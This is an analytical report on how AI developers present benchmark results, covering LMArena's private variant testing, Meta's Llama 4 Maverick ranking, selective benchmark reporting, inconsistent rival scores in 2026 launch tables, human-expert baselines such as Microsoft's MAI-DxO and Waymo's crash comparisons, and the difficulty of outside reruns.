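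Private testing also gives a company data, because each variant receives requests from the site's visitors. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena contests. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

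| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on Arena data got much better at answering Arena-style requests but no better at answering MMLU's academic questions. Such a gain is real and would show up again in a retest on the same site, but it may be of little use to a customer with different requests.

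### The operators' reply and the new rules

The site's operators, by then called LMArena, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. They estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

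That estimate matches the formula for 50 equally good variants, each scored with an error of about 5 points. The two sides' figures differ largely because LMArena counts only luck, while Singh and colleagues' simulation also includes real differences between variants. LMArena regards those differences as improvements and thinks it is good to help companies find their best model. For luck alone, LMArena's figure is more believable. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, which is small but could still decide the order of two close rivals.

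LMArena is also right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If luck adds 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 early votes, 3,000 new votes reduce that excess to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about one. But a company announces its score on launch day, when there are few or no new votes.

LMArena's objection to the experiment is weaker. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so there is no evidence that the copies differ, but nobody had suggested that they did. Publishing only the higher score would mislead because the gap was due to chance, whereas publishing it would have been fair if the gap had been real.

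LMArena objects that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. That correlation supports using ArenaHard to compare ordinary models, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answers that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also says its rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), as the operators were then called, did publish rules that month, including one that limited the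 public leaderboard to models that other people could use. However, LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

In May 2025, LMArena began labeling a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, and it removed the label after 2,000 new votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" label to the score of every model it had first tested anonymously, to be kept until enough new votes arrived.

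The site is now called Arena. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it publishes the result.

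Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on private tests, for example three variants at a time. For a company with 27 equally good variants, testing only three would cut the expected boost from luck by more than half. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. The preliminary mark shows readers that a score may change, but not how many variants the company tried.

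### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model, enough for second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which was different, and it ranked 32nd on April 12 (The Decoder, 2025).

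Meta replied that it tries out many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for conversation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article's headline is harsher than its details. LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name of the one it submitted. But Meta did not point out that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies.

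Meta was also rumoured to have trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, called this "simply not true". The problem with the ranking exists whether or not the rumour is true, since Meta had said that the ranked model was an experimental version.

Luck probably played a small part in the experimental version's high rank. If Meta had chosen the best of 27 equally good variants, luck would have added about 10 to 20 points, depending on the number of votes. A drop of 30 places looks too large for luck alone to explain, although The Decoder cautions that very small margins separated many models on the leaderboard. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the other variants scored, or whether Meta chose this one because of its score.

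The two versions more likely differed in how well they pleased voters. LMArena's style control setting adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. With this setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Style therefore explains some of its success, but the experimental version still ranked far above where the public version would land. More votes would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a model they couldn't download.

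### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A company with a single finished model can still choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose models A and B are equally good overall, but their scores on any one benchmark differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company that makes A runs both models on 20 benchmarks and publishes the results that most favour A.

| Benchmarks shown | Average lead of model A |
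|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 points |
| Best 15 | 0.8 points |
| Best 10 | 1.5 points |
| Best 5 | 2.4 points |
| Best 1 | 3.7 points |

The company that makes B could use the same 20 results to show B ahead by 2.4 points on five other benchmarks. Even if A were a point worse than B on average, it would still be 1.4 points ahead on its best five benchmarks.

A reader would not learn of this from ordinary statistics. If the company had picked the five benchmarks before seeing any results, chance would have produced a lead of 2.4 points or more only about one time in 300. A reader who assumes the company picked them in advance will therefore take the lead as strong evidence that A is better.

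Some differences between models reflect real differences in ability. If A really is better at programming and B at biology, the company can fairly publish results from five programming benchmarks to show that A is better at programming, but not to show that A is the better model overall.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how far this kind of selection can go in time-series forecasting, which means predicting later values of quantities such as tourist numbers or road traffic. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, they tested 13 methods on 13 datasets and ranked the methods by percentage error. They then looked for the selections of datasets that would make each method look best.

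Papers that introduce new forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13. With the right choice, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first, and 77% could finish in the top three. With only three datasets, 54% could come first and 92% could finish in the top three. With six, 77% could still finish in the top three, although Roque and colleagues calculate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. A neural network called TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but it could come first overall with a suitable choice of six.

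These figures show how selecting benchmarks could affect results, but they don't measure how often researchers do it. They may also overstate the problem for language models, whose rankings tend to be similar across capability tests. The developer of a weak model probably couldn't find five respected benchmarks on which it beats the leading models. But the leading models are often within a few points of each other, so their order can easily depend on the choice of benchmarks.

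Selection can make even a useless idea look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive*, a 2018 paper about a large collection of datasets, describes a deliberately silly method for comparing two time series that discards the first quarter of each and then applies the standard technique. On 20 hand-picked datasets, this method beat the standard technique every time, but on the whole archive it performed badly. An outsider who saw only the 20 results could not tell whether the researchers had chosen the datasets before or after running the test.

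### The benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records which benchmarks AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones.

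Most of the benchmarks do not allow comparisons between companies, because 146 of them (63.2%) were each used by only one developer. Of all the benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common, the 2025 questions of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

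Counting benchmarks this way understates the overlap, because a test that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared dozens of times. About three quarters of releases highlighted at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A reader can therefore often compare two models on a few well-known tests, but not on most of the results in either announcement.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 were first-party, meaning that a developer had wholly or partly created the benchmark and then scored its own models on it. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made itself. First-party benchmarks can't explain most of the fragmentation, because even if no other company had used any of the 36, there would still be 110 other benchmarks that only one developer highlighted.

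Baack and colleagues believe that first-party benchmarks are becoming more common, because 52.8% of the 36 in their data were published in 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. The difference could also arise if companies have steadily made a new test for each generation of models and dropped the old one. One year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The companies also disagreed about what the tests measured. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of programming ability, but companies presented it that way in only 53.7% of the releases that highlighted it. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba's labels included "post-training" and simply "text". Some of this is defensible, since programming takes reasoning, but if companies can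 change a test's heading with each release, they can use one good programming score to support claims about several abilities.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or for resistance to attacks that slip malicious instructions into a model's input. Developers usually put such results in *model cards*, longer technical documents that accompany a release. Baack and colleagues left model cards out because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public. Their data therefore shows what companies chose to emphasise, and a result missing from an announcement may be in the model card. Also, a single author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, although all three authors discussed the doubtful cases.

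The study has a more basic limit as evidence of selection, because it records the results that companies highlighted and nobody outside the companies knows which other benchmarks they ran. A company that ran 12 tests and published all 12 would look the same in this data as one that ran 60 and published the best 12. Companies do sometimes publish unfavourable results, as xAI did in its launch table for Grok 4.6.

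### Reasons for a missing result

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, list four reasons a benchmark may be missing from an announcement: the company didn't run the test, ran it without disclosing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or has a model to which the test doesn't apply. They could not tell from the public record which reason applied, so they labelled every gap "not reported".

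Some omissions are easy to defend, because a test can no longer separate the best models once they all score close to the maximum. Agarwal and Jain found that none of the four leading models in their comparison had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The missing scores almost certainly don't mean that the leading models would have done worse.

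Omitting results can even hurt the company itself. In Agarwal and Jain's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%, but they found no scores from Anthropic on three other coding benchmarks. A reader who looked only at those three might have thought Anthropic wasn't competing.

Faults in a test are another good reason to drop it, and OpenAI gave that reason when it retired SWE-bench Verified. But companies don't always drop faulty tests. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after the report. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up less than a fifth of the questions, so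 a company could reasonably have kept using the test, but it should have mentioned the problem.

Cost can also explain a missing result, mostly for small developers. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $40,000 for running nine models on nine benchmarks, and $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 alone. A university laboratory might well skip such tests, but for OpenAI or Google these sums are trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

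The pattern of omissions can help separate these reasons. When a test is saturated, several companies tend to drop it at about the same time, and their last published scores are close to the maximum. When a test is faulty, a company can publish the faults and drop the test for all its models, including those that score well. It is more suspicious if a company reports a benchmark for one model, omits it for the next, and brings it back when a later model does better. Even then, the gap might have an innocent cause, such as a test that wasn't ready in time for the launch.

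Outsiders can get better evidence by running the missing tests themselves. In the example with 20 benchmarks, the two models are about level overall, and model A leads by 2.4 points on the five that its maker published, so it must trail by about 0.8 points on the other 15. If the company had picked its five without looking at the results, A would be about level with B on the rest. One release is too little to show how the company chose, because chance alone moves the average of 15 such differences by about half a point. Over ten releases, chance would move the overall average by only about 0.16 points, and a consistent shortfall of 0.8 would be hard to explain unless the company was choosing benchmarks by their results.

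A company could show whether it published only its best results by listing every benchmark it ran on the final model, with each score or the reason for leaving it out. Readers would have to trust that the list was complete, unless the company had registered its tests in advance. The company could also report the same benchmarks for every release and announce any change to the set before it tests the next model.

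## Comparisons with rival models and with human experts

When a company launches a model and publishes a table of benchmark scores, it chooses which benchmarks and which other models to include. It also decides whether to test the other models itself or copy scores that somebody else measured. Any of these choices can change which model seems best, even if every score is correct.

### Four launch tables in one week

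In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, calls Muse Spark "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

All four companies reported a score on DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 programming tasks. Marie (2026) compared the announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and noted that a reader who saw nothing else might rank Muse Spark first for programming and Fable 5.1 far behind. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's figures come from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, which reproduces part of Google's table.

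| Model | Anthropic's figure | Google's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | | | 75.4% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 73.7% | | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | | | 67.4% |

Many of these figures are copied from other sources. Marie reports that Google and Meta both say they took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, and that OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 is identical to Anthropic's own. Meta ran its own test of Muse Spark, using the mini-swe-agent harness. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that the score from Meta's test was still missing from the public leaderboard on September 4.

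The three highest DeepSWE scores that companies reported for their own new models differ by 1.7 points, or about two tasks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that its model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost. The model leads GPT-5.6 Sol by one point, or about one task, so its low cost is a better reason to choose it than its lead.

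The gap between Fable 5.1 and the others is larger, but Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's 67.4% in its own five runs, while Google and Meta took the 74.0% for the older Opus 5 from Datacurve. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 failed some tasks, without saying how many, because it did more than they required, such as checking inputs, and the hidden tests rejected the result. Datacurve's audit had found very few such errors, so this explanation may account for only a small part of the gap.

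OpenAI's table has columns for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both released that week, but none for Muse Spark. Astra therefore has the highest DeepSWE score in the table, although Meta had reported a higher one, 75.4%. OpenAI included the 67.4% that Anthropic had measured on its own model, so a lack of outside confirmation would not by itself explain why it left out Meta's score.

All of the companies included some results in which their own model lost. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores almost eight points lower than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In Meta's table, Muse Spark scores lower than Opus 5 on most of the tests of office work and web research.

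### Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

The launch tables differ much more on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines the *binary* score as the share of tasks an agent completes in full, and the *partial* score as the average share of checkpoints it passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, so an agent can earn most of the partial credit for a task it doesn't finish.

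| Where the score for Opus 5 appears | Partial | Binary | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | Own run with corrected tasks and grading |
| Google's table | 75.4% | | Copied from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | | Benchmark authors' run, offline tasks only |
| Meta | 68.3% | 31.4% | Labelled as maximum effort |
| Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 77.7% | 44.3% | Maximum effort |

Anthropic fixed faults in the tasks and grading scripts, reported them to the benchmark's authors, and reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the same conditions as Fable 5.1, so its comparison of its own three models is fair. It warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with results on earlier releases of the benchmark.

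Google nevertheless copied the 75.4% score, as Marie reports. Agentpedia lists 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same comparison. If Google ran Gemini on the unmodified tasks, the corrections may explain part of that 16-point gap, in which case copying the score put Google's own model at a disadvantage.

OpenAI compared Astra with Claude results that, according to OpenAI's footnote, the benchmark's developers had reproduced under the official settings, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Astra scored 72.6% on that subset, 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5. It would have trailed the 75.4% from Anthropic's modified run by 2.8 points. OpenAI's choice was the better method, and it also happened to put OpenAI's model ahead.

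In Meta's table, Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by 1.4 points on the partial score and trails by 0.6 on the binary one. Both models score higher on the leaderboard, where Opus 5 leads by 8.1 points on the partial score and 5.1 on the binary one. Meta clearly didn't inflate its own model's score, but its table shows the two models much closer together than the leaderboard does.

Some of the spread in such numbers comes from the effort setting. On the leaderboard, Opus 5's partial score rises from 64.9% at medium effort to 77.7% at maximum. Between "high" and the next setting up, its partial score rises from 68.9% to 73.1%, but the share of tasks it completes falls from 36.9% to 33.3%. A company that wanted to make Opus 5 look weak could choose both the setting and the score to report.

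### Using a shared rival to compare tables

AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, shows an even larger disagreement.

| Model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | | 41.4% | |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | | | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 is the same model in all three columns, so its ability can't explain the 23-point difference. Marie suggests that the cause is a difference in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Artificial Analysis uses a version called AutomationBench-AA, and Meta's figures may come from that version, but this is unconfirmed.

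When two companies' tables include the same rival, readers can compare each new model with that rival before comparing the new models with each other. Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's. Directly comparing each company's score for its own model would put Muse Spark eight points ahead of Astra, which is probably wrong.

This method gives a likely order, but it doesn't convert scores from one table's scale to the other's. Opus 5 leads Sol by 3.6 points in Meta's table and by 8.8 in OpenAI's. The order could also change if a harness suits one of the models unusually well.

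### When copying a score is sound

Marie argues that copying a rival model's score can be better than retesting the model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup. The scores being compared should come from the same tasks and grading rule, with comparable effort, tools and attempts, and the table should name the copied score's source.

Anthropic's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close to this standard. Anthropic took Sol's score of 37.3% from the public leaderboard, where the model was run at maximum effort in OpenAI's coding tool. It ran its own models at maximum effort in Claude Code, then compared its results for two older Claude models with those on the leaderboard. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. Both differences are within the range of chance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and a mismatch of two or three points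 can't explain its lead of 18.5 points over Sol.

The same 55.8% gives weaker support to OpenAI's comparison, in which Astra scored 57.9%. Astra's lead is 2.1 points, and the standard error of Anthropic's score alone is about two points. Copied scores can establish a large lead, but establishing a small one requires the same people to test both models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* states that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless noted, and are for the highest reasoning setting available. Where no published score existed, Google ran the rival model through its developer's official interface. Mixing the two methods is reasonable, provided readers can tell which one produced each score.

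A copied score is misleading when only the new model gets improved conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of learning unfamiliar games, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. It ran Astra in a harness with two changed settings. OpenAI said the changes better matched real use and did not specifically target the test. The scores it lists for Sol and Opus 5, 7.8% and 30.2%, match earlier results in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A comment in kibae's forum thread on *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an estimate from the test's scorecard that Sol would score roughly 30% in the new harness.

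If that estimate is right, Astra's gain over Sol was about 70 points rather than 92. That is still a very large improvement, but press coverage gave the larger figure. The Next Web (2026) compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's "just 7.8%".

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with instructions that differed by a few lines. The grader fails a solution that edits files outside the task, even if the edits are useful. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such edits, but reported scores without that instruction. OpenAI gave Astra a message asking it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity. It said that the message resembled part of the one in its coding product and that it had not optimised the wording for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of the benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. Both companies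 disclosed what they did, and both choices are defensible, but a lead of 0.9 points under different instructions is almost no evidence that one model is better.

### Testing a rival's model again

New tests of rival models remove some of these problems. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark it created. It used one of its own models as the judge and adjusted scores for answer length.

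| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 63.4% |

Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points under OpenAI's procedure, but by only 0.1 with Anthropic's figure. Testing both models under the same procedure is fairer in principle. But OpenAI also wrote the benchmark and supplied the judge, so self-preference may account for part of the 2.5-point lead.

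Companies must also decide how to handle refusals by a rival's model. Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI left the Fable models out of several biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. On two other benchmarks, it used scores from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. For a laboratory choosing a product, a refusal is a failure, but someone comparing the models' underlying abilities would want the Mythos score. Companies should state which comparison their tables make.

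### Forty technical reports

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined how often developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, test rival models under the same conditions as their own. The sample was 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026, drawn at random from 64 that a widely used software library links to.

In eight of the 40 reports, the developers reran the models they compared against under one setup. Twenty-two reports copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and at least ten did neither. Eight included a third-party evaluation. The Mistral 7B report is an example of good practice because the French company Mistral reran every comparison model with its own testing software.

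Two language models from different companies read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that every passage they quoted existed, but no human checked whether they had interpreted it correctly. The first two models agreed well on these questions, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.73, where 1 is perfect, so the counts are usable as rough figures.

These findings can't be applied directly to the launch tables of September 2026, most of which were for closed models. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented. Among open-weight developers, though, copying scores was much more common than rerunning the tests. Türkoğlu accepts that copying is sometimes the only option and asks developers to mark the scores they copied, which is easy to do.

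### Microsoft's system and 21 physicians

A company can also compare its model with people. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while physicians averaged about 20%. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test, SDBench, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

The benchmark uses 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case record and reveals a finding only when asked. The score is the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis, and the researchers also add up the cost of the tests.

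MAI-DxO is a harness that makes a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose the next test. With OpenAI's o3, it reached 80% accuracy while spending 20% less on tests than the physicians. The 85.5% came from a setting that aimed for maximum accuracy.

The human experts were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, mostly in primary care. They worked on the most recent cases and could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that they had also worked without colleagues or textbooks, and said it wanted to measure unaided human performance.

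Measuring how well doctors diagnose unaided is legitimate, but patients with puzzling illnesses rarely depend on that ability. A family doctor who can't explain a rare blood disorder looks it up and refers the patient to a haematologist. Wired's 2025 report on the system quotes the MIT researcher David Sontag, who urged caution because doctors in practice use other tools.

An earlier Google experiment gives some idea of how much the missing tools matter. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues asked 20 clinicians to list possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal series. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten on 33.6% of the lists clinicians wrote unaided and 44.4% of those they wrote with search tools. For Google's model working alone, the figure was 59.1%. If search had also added about 11 points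 to the score of Microsoft's physicians, they would have solved about 30% of their cases. This is only a rough guide because the grading was different, but search alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 65 points.

Referring cases to specialists might close much more of the gap. The obvious comparison for a hard case is the specialist, or team of specialists, who would normally see it, and SDBench had no such group. Microsoft could reply that no single specialist covers all 304 cases as its system does. That breadth is an advantage for a patient who doesn't know which specialist to see, but much less of one for a patient who has already reached the right clinic.

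The choice of cases also limits the claim. The journal picks them because they are instructive and hard, and all of the patients have something to diagnose. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore can't show how the system handles common complaints, or how often it would diagnose a rare disease in a healthy person. A system that suspects a rare disease in every patient could do well on such cases and cause a lot of harm in a general practice. Microsoft said the system needed testing in real clinics.

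### Expertise, time and motivation

Human scores on another benchmark differed widely depending on who took the test. *GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues, contains difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. A company could describe a model that scored 50% as below or well above "human experts", depending on which group it chose.

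Both groups could earn bonuses for correct answers. Without bonuses, a volunteer may guess when a question gets tedious, so the human score measures patience as well as knowledge. A professional whose client is waiting has stronger reasons to check an answer than a participant in an experiment. A company that publishes a human baseline should therefore report how it paid and instructed the participants.

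The selection of questions can also distort the human score. GPQA Diamond, the subset that companies usually report, contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the non-experts' low score is partly a result of the selection. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra on this subset.

Comparisons of speed need the same care. Epoch AI gives a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person on an OSWorld 2.0 task, and OpenAI reports about 40 minutes for Astra in a simulation. The 40 minutes applies to the offline tasks, on which Astra earned 72.6% of the partial credit, so the two figures don't establish that Astra is more than twice as fast at completing the work. If a person has to find and finish what remains, the total time could be much longer than 40 minutes, and nobody has reported it.

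Some tests count a different resource. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity". Efficiency here is measured by the number of actions taken in the game and excludes the cost of computation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that this cost was $20,700 for the earlier Opus 5 run.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

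Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with people driving in everyday life. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These people drove their usual cars in their usual way and had strong reason to avoid a crash.

The right human crash rate for comparison is hard to find. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explain the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by the miles people drive there. They counted only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road that Waymo's cars used, which at that time excluded freeways. They also gave more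 weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ between a dense centre and a quiet suburb.

Waymo's method raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes, which favours Waymo. The company must report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while people often don't call the police, and the regulator estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. If the November figure includes this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the corrected human rate and about 26% of the uncorrected one (0.18 / 0.68). Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

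The human average includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers. It is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced a cross-section of its traffic, but not for a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo taxi. Still, to match Waymo, that driver would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver over the same distance.

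Newer cars could also explain the gap. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo, tested this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and still had 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. The insurer's data came from outside Waymo, but the study isn't an independent check because the two companies did it together.

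Philip Koopman, who studies vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars haven't covered enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three in 270 million miles. With so few expected, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to six or seven by chance alone.

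## What happens when outsiders rerun the tests

An outside rerun can reveal a fabricated or mistaken score, but most scores never get one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

### What a rerun has to match

A rerun needs the same model version, settings, harness and grading rule as the original test. These can differ even for a simple test like GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. Four common programs for running it word the instructions differently, and their default *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* varied the instructions and temperature on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got scores from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread on so few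 questions.

The model can be harder to identify than the settings. Testers usually reach a model through a service hosted on someone else's computers, where they can't inspect what is running. Sometimes outsiders can't get the tested version. For example, OpenAI measured the scores in its GPT-4 paper on an internal version, according to *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024).

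Many companies host the same open-weight models, and some compress the models or cap the length of their answers to save money. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted services with copies of the models that it ran itself, and found that 24 of the services scored lower by more than chance would explain.

When outsiders rerun a test, the score can depend heavily on which service they use to access the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best services Epoch tried and under 40% through two others. Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, so part of that difference reflects unreliable service. Epoch also found more problems with newer models, which are the ones people most want tested.

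A tester can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, did so for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It chose a compressed version because Z.ai, the Chinese developer, seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

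This is sensible, but it makes agreement between the two scores weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch describes testers trying different services until they can replicate a known score. A tester who looks for mistakes until the scores match tends to end up near the developer's figure, even if that figure is a little too high.

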